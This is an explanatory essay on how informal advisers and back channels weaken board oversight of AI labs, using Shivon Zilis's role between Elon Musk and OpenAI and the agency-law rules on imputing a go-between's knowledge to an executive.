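# Informal advisers and back channels between executives and AI labs: how they weaken oversight and how the law treats them

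## What formal oversight of an AI lab is, and how informal channels get around it

An AI lab is an organisation that trains large artificial intelligence models; OpenAI and Anthropic are two of the best known. Most labs are corporations, with a board of directors that oversees management, officers who run the daily business, and contracts that set out what investors, suppliers and partner companies may get from the lab. These make up the lab's formal governance, but much business happens outside it. Executives text each other, founders who have left stay in touch with those who remain, and investors call people they know.

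A back channel is a route by which information or influence passes between a lab and an outsider without going through the board or a contract. The term is neutral. A back channel often runs through one person. An informal adviser advises a lab or its leaders without a board seat, office or written mandate that defines the role. A liaison carries messages between a lab and an outside executive, openly or not, and an informal adviser can easily become one. Any harm from these arrangements depends on what formal oversight is supposed to achieve.

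### What a board does, and what investors may see

OpenAI, the lab in most of the documented episodes, is a Delaware corporation, like many American companies. Section 141(a) of the state's corporation law, in Delaware Code's *Board of directors*, puts the board in charge of a corporation's "business and affairs" unless the law or the company's founding certificate provides otherwise. Even majority shareholders do not run the company, and the law textbook at Open Casebook explains that shareholders have limited rights to oversee it. The board hires and dismisses the chief executive and approves the largest transactions. Most directors have other jobs and learn about the company mainly from management.

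In return for this power, directors owe fiduciary duties. *The Delaware Way*, published by the State of Delaware, lists these as loyalty and care. Care requires directors to inform themselves properly before deciding. Loyalty requires them to put the corporation's interest ahead of their own and anyone else's, including that of the investor who proposed them for the seat. Delaware courts defer to the business judgment of directors who have met both duties, and rarely ask whether the decision was a good one. The system therefore depends heavily on directors knowing the relevant facts and being free of hidden influence, and a back channel can undermine either condition.

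A nonprofit's directors have no stockholders to owe duties to. OpenAI accepted in its agreement with the California Department of Justice (2025) that its nonprofit's directors owe their duties to the organisation, its mission and its public beneficiaries. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents those beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

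Investors normally negotiate for information. The simplest way is a contract requiring the company to send them accounts, budgets or technical reports. A larger investor may get a board seat for someone it trusts, but that person is then bound by the duty of loyalty. Delaware's statute has no confidentiality rule for directors, but *The Board Observer* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) explains that their obligation to keep board information private comes from this duty.

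A board observer may attend meetings and see board papers but may not vote. Observers owe the corporation no fiduciary duty, so their access and their duty of confidentiality both depend on the contract. Holloway's *Example Observer Agreement* sets out the usual terms. The observer receives the notices, minutes and other papers that directors receive and must keep them confidential, and the company may in some circumstances withhold documents or exclude the observer from meetings. The law professors Packin and Alon-Beck (2024) regard observers as an essential link between start-ups and their backers. Their *Board Observers* (2025) lists what investors want from the role, including influence and an easier path through antitrust and foreign-investment rules. Microsoft once held a non-voting observer seat at OpenAI, which BusinessDay presents as a way to align the two companies while respecting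 antitrust law.

In every one of these arrangements somebody at the company agreed to let the outsider in and wrote down the terms.

### OpenAI's structure, 2015 to 2026

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the computer scientist Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the federal court in northern California described its early history in a January 2026 ruling, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw), and treated most of that history as undisputed. Musk and Altman were the first co-chairs, and Musk gave about $38 million. He resigned from the board in February 2018 but agreed to "continue to donate and advise", which made him an adviser with no stated role.

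In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary with a cap on investors' returns. Murray and Andhov (2026), in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, put the cap at up to 100 times the original stake, with anything above it going to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July for rights to as much as $20 billion of profit. It also contracted to build a supercomputer for OpenAI and to be its only cloud computing supplier. OpenAI moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the subsidiary. From then on, the nonprofit's directors were overseeing work done in another entity, and Microsoft's engineers had contractual reasons to be in constant touch with the people doing it.

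OpenAI's present structure dates from 28 October 2025, when the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, whose directors must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the shareholdings at that date: 26% for the Foundation, roughly 27% for Microsoft, and 47% for other investors and for current and former employees. The Foundation holds a special class of stock that lets it alone appoint the Group's directors, and it can also remove them. Microsoft has a slightly larger stake but appoints no directors, so it must get any information or influence through its contracts or through people.

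Murray and Andhov are sceptical of this control. They accept that the Foundation formally controls the Group, but describe the enterprise in practice as a profit-seeking one "with a charitable shareholder". Their best evidence is that the nonprofit board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and pressure from Microsoft and the staff reversed the decision within five days. That episode is stronger evidence against the old board's control than against the 2025 rules, which no comparable dispute has yet tested.

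Nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the Group's board, as do David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, two bankers who joined in July 2026. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) presents their arrival as preparation for a stock market listing that could come in 2027. Two directors serve the Foundation alone and attend the Group's board as observers: Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who joined in September 2026.

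### The people who recur

- Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and launched a rival lab, xAI, in 2023.
- Sam Altman is OpenAI's chief executive and a member of its board.
- Greg Brockman, co-founder and president of OpenAI, kept private notes that later became evidence in court.
- Shivon Zilis, a venture capitalist, advised OpenAI from 2016, sat on its board from 2020 to 2023, and has held senior posts at Musk's companies; she and Musk have four children.
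- Satya Nadella is Microsoft's chief executive.
- Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn and an early backer of OpenAI, was for some years a director of both OpenAI and Microsoft.
- Dee Templeton, a Microsoft vice president, took up the company's observer seat at OpenAI after November 2023.

Zilis's position is the hardest to describe. California Insider calls her an "informal adviser" from 2016 and dates her board seat to 2020. *Shivon Zilis was caught between Elon Musk, OpenAI, and motherhood* (Hinchliffe, 2026) gives the same years. Yet Judge Gonzalez Rogers, writing about emails from 2017, identified Zilis as "an OpenAI board member and Musk employee". The judge probably applied a later title to an earlier date, an easy mistake because nobody defined the role when it began. Zilis testified that she met Musk in 2016 through her advisory work for OpenAI and that her posts at Tesla, xAI and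 Neuralink, his brain-implant company, came afterwards, according to the Colorado broadcaster KRDO.

Much of what is publicly known about these people's private dealings, including Zilis's messages to Musk, comes from a lawsuit Musk filed in August 2024. He alleged that Altman and Brockman took his donations for a charity and then turned it into a business, with Microsoft's help. OpenAI and Microsoft deny it. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and Murray and Andhov stress that the jury never decided whether he was right. Musk said he would appeal. The case therefore produced many documents and hours of testimony, but very few findings about who behaved badly.

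### Four ways a back channel weakens oversight

Back channels pose at least four separate problems, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others. The examples are invented.

*An outsider learns what the board has not agreed to share.* A researcher mentions over dinner to a friend at a chip supplier that the lab's next model is three months late, and the supplier raises its price. The researcher meant no harm, and the friend may not have asked, but the board has lost its chance to decide who should know. The confidentiality terms in an observer's contract exist to protect that choice.

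*A decision-maker has a tie the board does not know about.* For example, a director might vote to release a model without mentioning that her brother's fund earns a bonus if the launch comes before June. Recusal would require her to withdraw from the discussion and decision, and not to see the papers for it. Her failure to recuse herself is a problem even though no confidential information need leak and the vote may otherwise follow procedure. The California agreement requires a majority of the Group's directors to have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment, but the board determines whether they meet that requirement, and it can only consider the relationships it knows about.

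*An outsider can shape a decision without answering for it.* For example, a retired founder with no board seat might call the chief executive every week and persuade him to cancel safety tests that the founder thinks are a waste of time. The chief executive still answers to the directors for the cancellation, but they can't question the founder, dismiss him or hold him to a duty, and they hear his reasons second-hand, if at all. In California, a person who knows that someone is breaching a fiduciary duty and gives substantial help can be liable for it, and Musk brought that claim against Microsoft. But the test requires actual knowledge of the particular breach, and an outsider who only pressed a strong opinion on a friend will rarely meet it.

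*No record is left.* For example, two chief executives might settle the terms of a data-sharing deal in messages that delete themselves after a week, while the minutes note only that the board approved "the partnership". The lack of a record makes each of the other problems harder to find and prove. It also leaves people who gave blameless advice by telephone unable to show later what they said. OpenAI's early years are unusually well documented because the participants wrote so much down in emails, texts and Brockman's notes, and a court then made them produce it.

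The four do not always occur together in practice. For example, a director who fully discloses a relationship can still pass on a secret, and a leak can be in a company email account where anyone can read it.

### Why the stakes are higher at a lab, and why informal advice survives anyway

Banks and drug companies have these problems too, but at an AI lab a few directors may decide whether a powerful system is released to the public. Under the terms that both attorneys general obtained in 2025, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security, the Group's directors may consider only the mission, not the stockholders' financial interests. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) said he joined because of a meaningful risk, in the very near term, that rapidly improving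 AI will permanently escape human control. Even if he greatly overestimates that risk, it matters who informally influences the committee.

Informal channels can get around these safeguards. The mission-only rule governs what directors may weigh, but if an investor privately tells a director that they want an early launch, the director can present that wish in the meeting as an argument about safety. Kolter, as the committee's chair, has a right to the information that the Group's directors regularly receive, and to any further safety information that goes to the Group's board. If an engineer texts a warning to the chief executive, who passes it to a partner company, the warning has not gone to the board, and the agreement's wording gives Kolter no right to it. The attorneys general are even further removed, and California's consent expressly relies on information that OpenAI and its advisers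 supplied.

Informal contact is also useful, so its risks do not by themselves mean that labs should forbid it. Directors who must judge a new model's dangers will want to consult experts, few of whom want a contract before they talk. Go-betweens can also maintain a working relationship when the principals cannot do so themselves. Zilis said in court of Musk and OpenAI's founders that "Candidly they were kind of bad at speaking together sometimes", and described carrying messages between them as a service to both sides. She is an interested witness, but nothing in her account is implausible. The same contact can help while the two sides want the same thing and become a danger once they compete, even if nobody changes how they talk.

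A lab can disclose such ties. When Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, he remained an adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates advanced models. The two roles appear to conflict. The OpenAI Foundation named the government post in its announcement and said he would recuse himself at the Center from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

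## Tracing a channel: Shivon Zilis between Elon Musk and OpenAI, 2016 to 2023

Nobody disclosed Shivon Zilis's work between Elon Musk and OpenAI as the OpenAI Foundation disclosed Christiano's government post. Most of what outsiders know about it came out because Musk sued and both sides had to hand over their messages. An investigator reconstructs a channel like this by dating every message and change of role, then asking who knew about each at the time.

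Messages from the period are the best evidence because the people writing them were not trying to persuade a jury. Testimony from 2026 is weaker because Zilis, Musk and Brockman all had an interest in how her conduct looked. Zilis had also been Musk's co-plaintiff for a time, though Gold reports in *How a mother of Elon Musk's children became a key witness* that she left the case at her own request before the trial. The lawyers' descriptions of her are allegations. Judge Gonzalez Rogers mentioned her in several orders, but mostly as background to other questions, and the jury gave no verdict on her conduct.

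Some of the original documents are public. A dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing data and AI models, lists trial exhibits by number and gives the party that offered each one and the date of its admission. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects emails among the four founders that the lawsuit and OpenAI's blog posts made public. Musk tried to exclude evidence of his relationship with Zilis from the trial, arguing that it was irrelevant and prejudicial. The judge allowed it but barred questions about his possible ketamine use, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sam Altman et al. "May Not Inquire into Musk's Ketamine Use"* (2026).

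### Her roles, and who knew of them

| Date | Role or event | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Zilis becomes an unpaid adviser to OpenAI, meets Musk there and has a brief romantic encounter with him | The founders knew of the advice; Brockman testified that he learned of the relationship only after 2021 |
| By September 2017 | She works for Musk and carries messages in the founders' talks | Musk, his staff and OpenAI's founders |
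| February 2018 | Musk leaves the board; she asks him whether to stay close to OpenAI | The founders knew that she stayed; the exchange was private |
| 2018 to 2020 | She gives Musk and his aide Sam Teller some information about OpenAI | Musk and Teller; how much OpenAI's leaders knew is unclear |
| 2020 | She joins OpenAI's board | OpenAI's leaders, who knew that she worked for Musk |
| 2021 | She has twins, with Musk as the father | Zilis and Musk, under a confidentiality agreement |
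| July 2022 | She tells Altman and Brockman who the father is | OpenAI's board, and soon the public |
| February 2023 | She tells a friend that she must resign | The friend |
| March 2023 | She leaves the board; Musk starts xAI | OpenAI, then the press |

Zilis testified that Brockman initially offered to make her chief operating officer, but OpenAI had no products yet and she saw little for someone in that role to do. She offered ten hours a week of unpaid advice instead. Local News Matters, a San Francisco Bay Area news site, also reports her saying that she then took jobs at Tesla, Neuralink and SpaceX and worked 80 to 100 hours a week finding and fixing bottlenecks. Musk described her in court as a senior adviser and "chief of staff".

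Sources differ on when Zilis became an OpenAI director. Press reports of her testimony give 2020, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) that Zilis "was a member from March 2019 until her resignation in March 2023".

The March 2019 date is an allegation from the complaint, which Zilis had joined by the time the judge summarised it. It is the date she allegedly became a member, and a nonprofit corporation can have members, whose position loosely resembles that of shareholders, as well as directors. OpenAI (2025), in its motion for summary judgment, described Musk as both "a director and member", so Zilis could have become a member in 2019 and a director in 2020. Alternatively, the complaint's drafters may simply have written "member" when they meant "board member" and put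 her start a year too early, since they date the end of Musk's membership to his resignation in February 2018, which was from the board. The judge's summary also describes Zilis as a former employee of OpenAI, which fits badly with her working ten unpaid hours a week.

The same judge later described Zilis as a board member in 2017, but this is easier to discard, since Zilis testified that Altman invited her onto the board after Musk had left it. The best-supported dates for her directorship are therefore 2020 to March 2023. The board's resolution appointing her would settle the matter, and OpenAI's tax returns might too, because American charities must list their directors in them. A year's difference matters because OpenAI announced its for-profit subsidiary in March 2019, when, according to the press's dates, Zilis was still an adviser without a director's duties.

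### Carrying messages in the 2017 talks

In August and September 2017 the four founders were looking for a way to pay for far more computing power. They considered forming a for-profit company in which Musk would hold a majority, or letting Tesla absorb OpenAI. Zilis discussed the options with the founders and often reported what she heard to Musk and to Sam Teller, another of his employees. Anyone tracing the channel has to search Teller's messages too, because news could reach Musk's office through him without Musk opening an email.

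Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's private fortune, was also an intermediary, but his role was financial, as far as the court's orders show. Musk gave through charitable funds at Vanguard and Fidelity and through a sponsor, YC.org, which passed the donations on. Judge Gonzalez Rogers cited Birchall's deposition when she wrote that nobody had identified a gift that these organizations failed to forward as directed. A search of Musk's phone alone would miss much of this activity.

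Musk broke off the talks on 20 September with an email telling the others to start something of their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit. He would pay nothing more until they firmly committed to stay. Altman answered him directly the next day. Brockman sent his reassurance through Zilis, emailing her that he would "like to continue with the non-profit structure". According to the January 2026 order on FindLaw, Altman also told her that he was "[g]reat with keeping non-profit and continuing to support it". That wording reads more like somebody's note of a conversation than a sentence Altman wrote. An investigator would want to know whose words they are, because a liaison's summary can easily make a speaker sound firmer than he was.

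Zilis also carried Musk's terms to OpenAI. In early October, according to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), she told Brockman and Sutskever that Musk wanted them to commit to the nonprofit. He asked for two more board seats and a promise that they would not quit for a set period, which the trial evidence put at two years. He also wanted them to agree not to recruit OpenAI's staff if they later left. They considered these terms but never accepted them. When they asked her whether a for-profit company with Musk was still possible, she said he had told her it could be, but not for another six to nine months.

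OpenAI's post describes Zilis at this point as "Elon's liaison to OpenAI", and everyone in the talks seems to have understood that. Both sides found her useful. She testified that some subjects went badly by text and that the founders wanted to catch Musk when he was "in a good headspace". She worked closely enough with him to choose when he heard a proposal, a modest form of influence that can still decide the answer.

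Zilis sometimes took a more active part. In his notes of 6 November, Brockman recorded a conversation in which she asked how OpenAI would ever raise billions as a nonprofit. It is unclear from the note whether she was giving her own view or preparing him for Musk's. She also relayed to Sutskever Musk's idea of joining OpenAI to Tesla, where the work on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across most mental tasks) might be "buried" inside a car company. She defended the word in court, saying that all four founders hoped to avoid starting an arms race.

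Eight years later, Judge Gonzalez Rogers let Musk's fraud claim go to trial. She included the assurances that Zilis had relayed from Altman and Brockman among the statements a jury might treat as false representations to Musk. OpenAI denies that anyone lied to him. It says Brockman and Sutskever rejected his terms because accepting them and then creating a for-profit without his approval would have been deceptive.

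### The text of February 2018

Musk resigned from the board on 20 February 2018. Huddleston (2018), in *Elon Musk Is Leaving the Board of an AI Safety Group*, reported that OpenAI publicly said he was leaving to avoid conflicts with his work at Tesla and Tesla's own AI. In private, he and Zilis were discussing whom Tesla might hire, and on the day he resigned she suggested that he might be able to get Sutskever. According to California Insider, Musk thought in the same exchange that OpenAI would stand "little chance" of becoming a major player once he focused on an AGI lab at Tesla. Zilis pointed out in court that he never built one.

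The most damaging document for Zilis is a text she sent Musk that month. She asked whether he wanted her to remain "close and friendly" to OpenAI, so as "to keep info flowing", or to start distancing herself from it. She wrote that the "trust game" was about to get tricky and that she would appreciate guidance on "how to do right by you". Musk chose "close and friendly" and added that he would actively try to move three or four people from OpenAI to Tesla. He expected more to follow without being recruited.

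The exact date of the exchange affects how bad it looks. Gold places it after Musk had left the board, while California Insider places it at his resignation. If Zilis wrote on 16 February, Musk had four days left as a director and was still entitled to know a good deal about OpenAI's business. But she was asking about the period after he left, when he would be an outsider. Press accounts are a poor guide to the date and wording of her question. Hinchliffe mentions it right after the events of 2023, so a reader could easily misdate it by five years. Reporters also word it slightly differently, which is a good reason to find the exhibit itself.

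Zilis told the jury she had wanted to learn whether Musk, "in his heart of hearts", wished to continue with OpenAI. She said he and the other founders were going through a "weird half breakup", in which they still met and he still gave money. Musk did keep giving money, paying just under $10 million towards OpenAI's office space over the next three years. But Zilis had not remembered the half-breakup explanation at her deposition, according to techyes' *Musk altman trial shivon zilis testimony* (2026), an openly sarcastic report of her evidence. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy joked about the recovered memory, and the judge sustained an objection to the joke.

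Her explanation is a plausible description of the mood in early 2018. It explains less well the phrase about information, or why she asked Musk, and apparently nobody at OpenAI, how to handle the trust problem. Musk's answer then gave her a secret to keep from OpenAI, which was that he planned to recruit its people. OpenAI would have wanted to know this, and nobody has reported that she warned it.

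### What reached Musk after he left

Zilis acknowledged in her testimony that after February 2018 she sometimes gave Musk and Teller information about what was happening at OpenAI. The reports do not list what she told them. The January 2026 order comes closest to a judicial statement on the subject, in one sentence: "Those close to Musk received intel on OpenAI's plans."

It is easy to read too much into that sentence. Judge Gonzalez Rogers included it in a factual background that she described as undisputed unless otherwise noted, and she cited five exhibits for it, but she did not name who supplied or received the information. Zilis was close to Musk, so she may have received information as well as, or instead of, supplying it. The judge also did not call the contact improper. She was deciding whether the case should go to trial, and the sentence is part of her account of how OpenAI set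 up its for-profit arm in 2019.

Altman was also informing Musk openly, so Musk could have learned much of what a back channel might have told him about the new company's existence from Altman's own messages. Altman sent him a draft term sheet for the company on 31 August 2018 and a draft announcement on 6 March 2019, and Musk answered neither. On 11 March, after the news had reached the press, Musk asked Altman to make clear that he had no financial interest in the for-profit arm. Eddy confronted Zilis with documents showing that Musk had considered investing in the for-profit arm before declining, though he was "supportive in spirit".

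The judge found no evidence, however, that Altman had told Musk the specifics of the cap on investors' profits or informed him that OpenAI had moved nearly all its assets out of the nonprofit. If Zilis or anyone else passed on those facts, Musk got information through the channel that he had not received in the open correspondence.

Both sides had reasons to slant their accounts of this part of the story. Anything Musk learned before August 2021 helped OpenAI argue that he had sued too late, as the jury eventually found. OpenAI's lawyers therefore wanted it to look as if he had learned a lot through Zilis, while Musk wanted it to look as if he had learned little. Zilis was answering questions about messages that embarrassed her and could damage the case of Musk, whom she lived with for part of the time.

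### On the board

Zilis said that Altman asked her to become a director and that she accepted because few people anywhere were pursuing AGI for the benefit of humanity. Altman knew about her ties to Musk's companies. OpenAI has described the arrangement in friendly terms, saying she "helped us navigate Elon's moods" when he lashed out.

Altman was still using Zilis this way in her last weeks as a director. On 9 February 2023 he texted her to ask whether it would be a "good idea for me to tweet something nice about Elon". Musk had sent Altman a message about being left out of a photograph from OpenAI's first day, and Altman wanted to say publicly how much he and others looked up to Musk. He posted the praise less than a week later. The Daily Beast found the exchange in an exhibit to one of Musk's court filings.

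So Zilis remained a go-between after she joined the board, and OpenAI's chief executive relied on her in that role. She denies giving Musk information about the company's business. Asked whether it was part of her job as a director to funnel information to him, she answered "Certainly not", which literally addresses only what the job required. She also gave a broader, more useful denial, testifying that she did not discuss her work at OpenAI with Musk once she was on the board. Neither answer covers the years before 2020. Gold concludes that the evidence showed her acting in effect as a conduit between Musk and OpenAI's leaders until 2023, but she may have passed on soothing messages without sharing any board papers.

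Zilis's votes are the best evidence in her favour. She approved OpenAI's multibillion-dollar deals with Microsoft in 2021 and 2023, and Musk has called the second the point at which the other founders "stole the charity". A director who took instructions from him would probably not have voted for it, unless he had not yet made up his mind. She says her view of OpenAI changed later, after Musk criticised the investment and Nadella helped bring Altman back as chief executive. But even if she voted independently, her votes are little evidence of whether she kept OpenAI's information confidential.

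Zilis's personal relationship with Musk was a separate problem, and she did keep part of it from the board. Towards the end of 2020 Musk, who was encouraging the people around him to have children, offered to be a donor. She accepted, and had twins by IVF in 2021. She had signed a confidentiality agreement, and even her own father did not know the twins were Musk's. She told the court that it made no sense to expose the children to the security risks of being close to Musk, particularly if he was only a donor. OpenAI's other directors went at least six months without knowing that she had children with the company's estranged co-founder.

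In July 2022 Business Insider told Zilis that it was about to publish the story, and she testified that she then told Altman and Brockman. But Brockman said he had been her friend for more than a decade and learned from public reporting that Musk was the father. The two accounts may differ by only hours or days, since by her account she told them shortly before publication. A dated message would show whether OpenAI's leaders heard it from her first.

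Brockman also testified that Zilis had described the pregnancy as the result of IVF and her relationship with Musk as "entirely platonic". That may have been a fair description in 2022, but it left out the romantic encounter that Zilis said in court had happened soon after she and Musk met. If Brockman's memory is right, the directors deciding whether she could stay had an incomplete account.

Some board members wanted Zilis removed. Brockman said that he and Altman voted to keep her because "We trusted her to keep the [Musk] conflict under control." They valued the connection to Musk that troubled their colleagues. None of the reported testimony mentions conditions on her staying, such as recusal from matters involving Musk's companies. She may have had a legal duty to tell the board sooner, but once she had told them, the board shared responsibility for managing the conflict.

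### The resignation

On 25 February 2023 Zilis texted a friend that she had to resign from OpenAI's board. OpenAI's side put the conversation into evidence as exhibit DX-1017 on the day she testified. She wrote that Musk's "effort has become well known" and that once "the father of your babies starts a competitive effort" and plans to recruit from OpenAI, "there is nothing to be done". She was "bummed" to leave, because the seat had been a good way to keep contributing while she raised children. The friend suggested that Musk put her on the board of "the new thing" instead.

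Zilis left OpenAI's board in March 2023. Peterson reported the move in *Shivon Zilis, Musk Associate, Leaves OpenAI Board*, citing a person familiar with it, and identified her as director of operations at Neuralink. Musk's lawyers say xAI was founded the same month, so she appears to have left promptly.

OpenAI alleges, however, that she knew of Musk's plan while she was a director and before the public did. Her text supports this in part, since it shows that by 25 February she knew both that he was starting a competitor and that he would recruit from OpenAI. The phrase "well known" suggests that others knew by then too, at least in their circle, but the text doesn't show when she first heard. That date matters more than the date of her resignation because Microsoft agreed to its $10 billion investment in January 2023. If Zilis already knew of Musk's plans when she voted on the deal, she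 was helping to decide OpenAI's future with knowledge of a rival that her fellow directors may have lacked. The reported evidence doesn't show whether she knew by then. When Altman texted her on 9 February to ask how to please Musk, she may already have known that Musk was about to compete with him.

### The two readings

OpenAI's lawyers portrayed Zilis as a Musk ally and, in effect, a covert liaison, who kept doing his bidding inside the company after relations turned hostile and helped with his plans to poach its staff. Zilis said she was trying for "maximum possible achievable alignment between the parties". Asked about divided loyalties, she said her allegiance was to the best outcome of AI for humanity. Her answer closely matches the mission of OpenAI's nonprofit, though it would be a strange one from a director of an ordinary company. It doesn't settle whom she would have obeyed when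 Musk and the board disagreed about what humanity needed.

OpenAI's case is weak where it calls Zilis's role "covert". Its founders knew in 2017 that she spoke for Musk, offered her a board seat afterwards, and kept her on the board in 2022 because she could manage him. They can fairly complain about what they didn't know, mainly the February 2018 exchange, the children, and whatever she had heard about xAI before she resigned.

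Zilis's account is strongest on the 2017 talks and weakest on the period just after Musk left. In a 2018 text she asked him whether to keep information flowing, and by her own evidence she sometimes supplied it. She was probably not yet a director, so the duties that would make this a plain breach probably did not bind her. A lawyer who pleaded the text as a breach of a director's duty would first have to prove that she was a director when she sent it. There is little public evidence that she leaked information after she became one, and her clearest failing in that later period was keeping silent about who had fathered her children. Calling her a "mole" or a "peacemaker" for all seven years hides the difference between her conduct before and after she joined the board.

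## Deciding whether what a go-between knows counts as the executive's knowledge

Musk said he did not discover what OpenAI had allegedly done to him until 2023. By then Zilis had spent seven years at OpenAI, first as an adviser and then as a director, and she probably learned some of it sooner. If the law treated her knowledge as his, he could have lost the right to sue because of facts she knew and he did not. Under this rule, called imputation, what an agent knows counts as known to the principal, the person the agent acts for.

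The same issue can arise for any executive who uses a liaison. If he denies knowing that a partner lab's model failed a safety test, the simplest way to rebut him is to produce a message in which the liaison told him. If no such message exists, agency law matters because it may treat the liaison's knowledge as the executive's.

### Whether the go-between is an agent

American lawyers usually start with the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of court-made rules that the American Law Institute published in 2006. Courts often follow it, though it is not a statute. The Supreme Court held in O'Melveny & Myers v. FDIC (1994) that state law governs whether an agent's knowledge counts as the principal's when the claims arise under state law, so California's rules matter too.

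Under section 1.01 of the Restatement, an agency exists when two people agree that one will act on the other's behalf and under the other's control. They don't need a salary arrangement or a written contract, and what they call the relationship does not decide whether it is an agency. A friend who volunteers gossip about a lab is not an agent, even if the gossip is useful. If the executive asks the friend to keep in touch with the lab and report back, and the friend agrees, the friend may have become an agent.

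Musk's testimony provides some support for calling Zilis his agent. He described her as his "chief of staff" and agreed in court that she facilitated communication between him and OpenAI (Ruwitch, 2026). But her jobs at Tesla and Neuralink made her an agent of those companies. What a Tesla employee knows may count as Tesla's knowledge, but it does not automatically count as the knowledge of Tesla's chief executive, who is another agent of the company. Musk was suing over his own donations, so OpenAI would have needed to show that Zilis dealt with OpenAI for him personally.

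The best evidence that she acted as his agent is their exchange in February 2018, when she asked for his direction on whether to keep information flowing and he told her to stay close. But one exchange is weak evidence of an agency that lasted for years, so a careful lawyer would also look for later instructions from him and reports she sent in response.

### What the law imputes

Under the main rule, in Section 5.03, a principal has notice of a fact that an agent knows, or has reason to know, if the fact is material to the agent's duties to the principal. This is true even if the agent never passed the fact on.

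Suppose an executive sends an aide to negotiate a data centre lease. The landlord's engineer tells the aide that the site will have no power until next year, but the aide forgets to tell the executive. If the executive later sues the landlord for hiding the delay, a court will probably treat him as having known about it. Without this rule, people could avoid learning inconvenient facts by sending someone else to their meetings.

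The agent's duties limit which of the agent's knowledge counts as the executive's. News about OpenAI's corporate structure had nothing to do with Zilis's work for Musk if he employed her only to clear production bottlenecks at Tesla, but it was central to that work if he also relied on her to keep him informed about OpenAI. California's version of the rule, section 2332 of its Civil Code, similarly covers what the agent "ought, in good faith" and with ordinary care, to tell the principal.

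Under a separate rule in section 5.02, a message deliberately given to an agent counts as notice to the principal if the agent has authority to receive it, or reasonably appears to. This rule would have been awkward for both sides. Musk's fraud claim relied partly on assurances that Altman and Brockman had sent him through Zilis in 2017, so it is hard to see why warnings given to her should not also count as given to him. But OpenAI, in its motion for summary judgment, dismissed one of those assurances as a "second-hand report", "filtered through Shivon Zilis", so it could not easily have argued that she was a reliable messenger for the warnings.

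### When the agent acts against the principal

Under the adverse-interest exception in Section 5.04, the law does not impute an agent's knowledge to the principal if the agent acts against the principal in the matter, intending to serve solely the agent's own purposes or someone else's. If the landlord had bribed the aide to keep quiet about the power supply, the law would not treat the executive as knowing about the problem. The word "solely" makes the exception narrow, because the knowledge of an agent with mixed motives still counts as the principal's.

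The exception has limits. The law still imputes the agent's knowledge to the principal when that is necessary to protect an outsider who dealt with the principal in good faith, which the bribing landlord could not claim to have done. It also does so when the principal approved what the agent did or knowingly kept the benefit.

Zilis's votes for the Microsoft deals that Musk later attacked show that she was independent in her work for OpenAI. Musk might have argued that she was acting against him, but the votes do not show that she betrayed him in whatever task he had given her. She had also begun the lawsuit as his co-plaintiff, which makes it even harder to describe her as his adversary.

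### When the agent is also a director somewhere else

A different exception matters more for back channels. Under section 5.03(b), the law does not impute a fact to the principal if the agent owes someone else a duty not to disclose it to the principal. Directors must keep the board's confidences, so a director who also works for an outside executive will often have to withhold the information that executive most wants. California's wording has much the same result, since an agent acting in good faith can hardly be expected to reveal what another duty forbids her to reveal.

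Microsoft's March 2021 investment is a good test. According to FindLaw's text of the January 2026 order, Microsoft invested $2 billion, with a right to redeem up to $12 billion. Zilis, by then a director, voted for the investment. Even if she was also Musk's agent, her confidential knowledge of the terms should not count as his, because she had no right to share it with him.

It is less clear whether Zilis owed OpenAI a duty of confidentiality while she was an unpaid adviser. An adviser may owe that duty under a signed agreement, or because the information was obviously private in the circumstances. The reported evidence does not show what, if anything, she signed. If she owed no such duty when OpenAI set up its for-profit arm, imputation is easier to argue for 2018 and 2019 than for her later years on the board.

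The exception for confidential information only stops the law from treating an executive as knowing what his go-between knows. If the go-between is a director who breaks her duty of confidentiality and tells him, he actually knows, and can't rely on her duty to deny it. In practice, though, an executive whose go-between leaks board secrets by telephone can point to the confidentiality she is breaching, and will often succeed unless someone can prove the calls took place. Investigators should therefore put most of their effort into finding out what she actually told him.

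Imputing knowledge is less controversial when the principal is a company, because a company can know things only through people. In the January order, the judge treated Microsoft executives' emails and meeting notes as evidence of what Microsoft knew, without discussing agency law.

### When enough clues count as knowledge

An executive can also lose a claim because of what he should have found out for himself. In California, the time limit for suing can start when he has inquiry notice, which means he knows enough that a reasonable person would investigate.

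In Jolly v. Eli Lilly & Co. (1988), the California Supreme Court held that a woman who suspected drug makers of wrongdoing had to investigate and could not "wait for the facts to find her". In Fox v. Ethicon Endo-Surgery (2005), the same court held that the limitations period does not start if a reasonable investigation would not have revealed the basis for that particular claim. Someone in Musk's position could therefore reply that nothing was suspicious enough to require an investigation, or that an investigation would not have revealed the basis for the claim.

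The relationship between the parties also matters. Under Hobart v. Hobart Estate Co. (1945), a person dealing with a fiduciary need not be as suspicious as a stranger would. Musk alleged that his donations had created a charitable trust, which would have made OpenAI answerable for them much as a trustee is.

### The dates in Musk v. Altman

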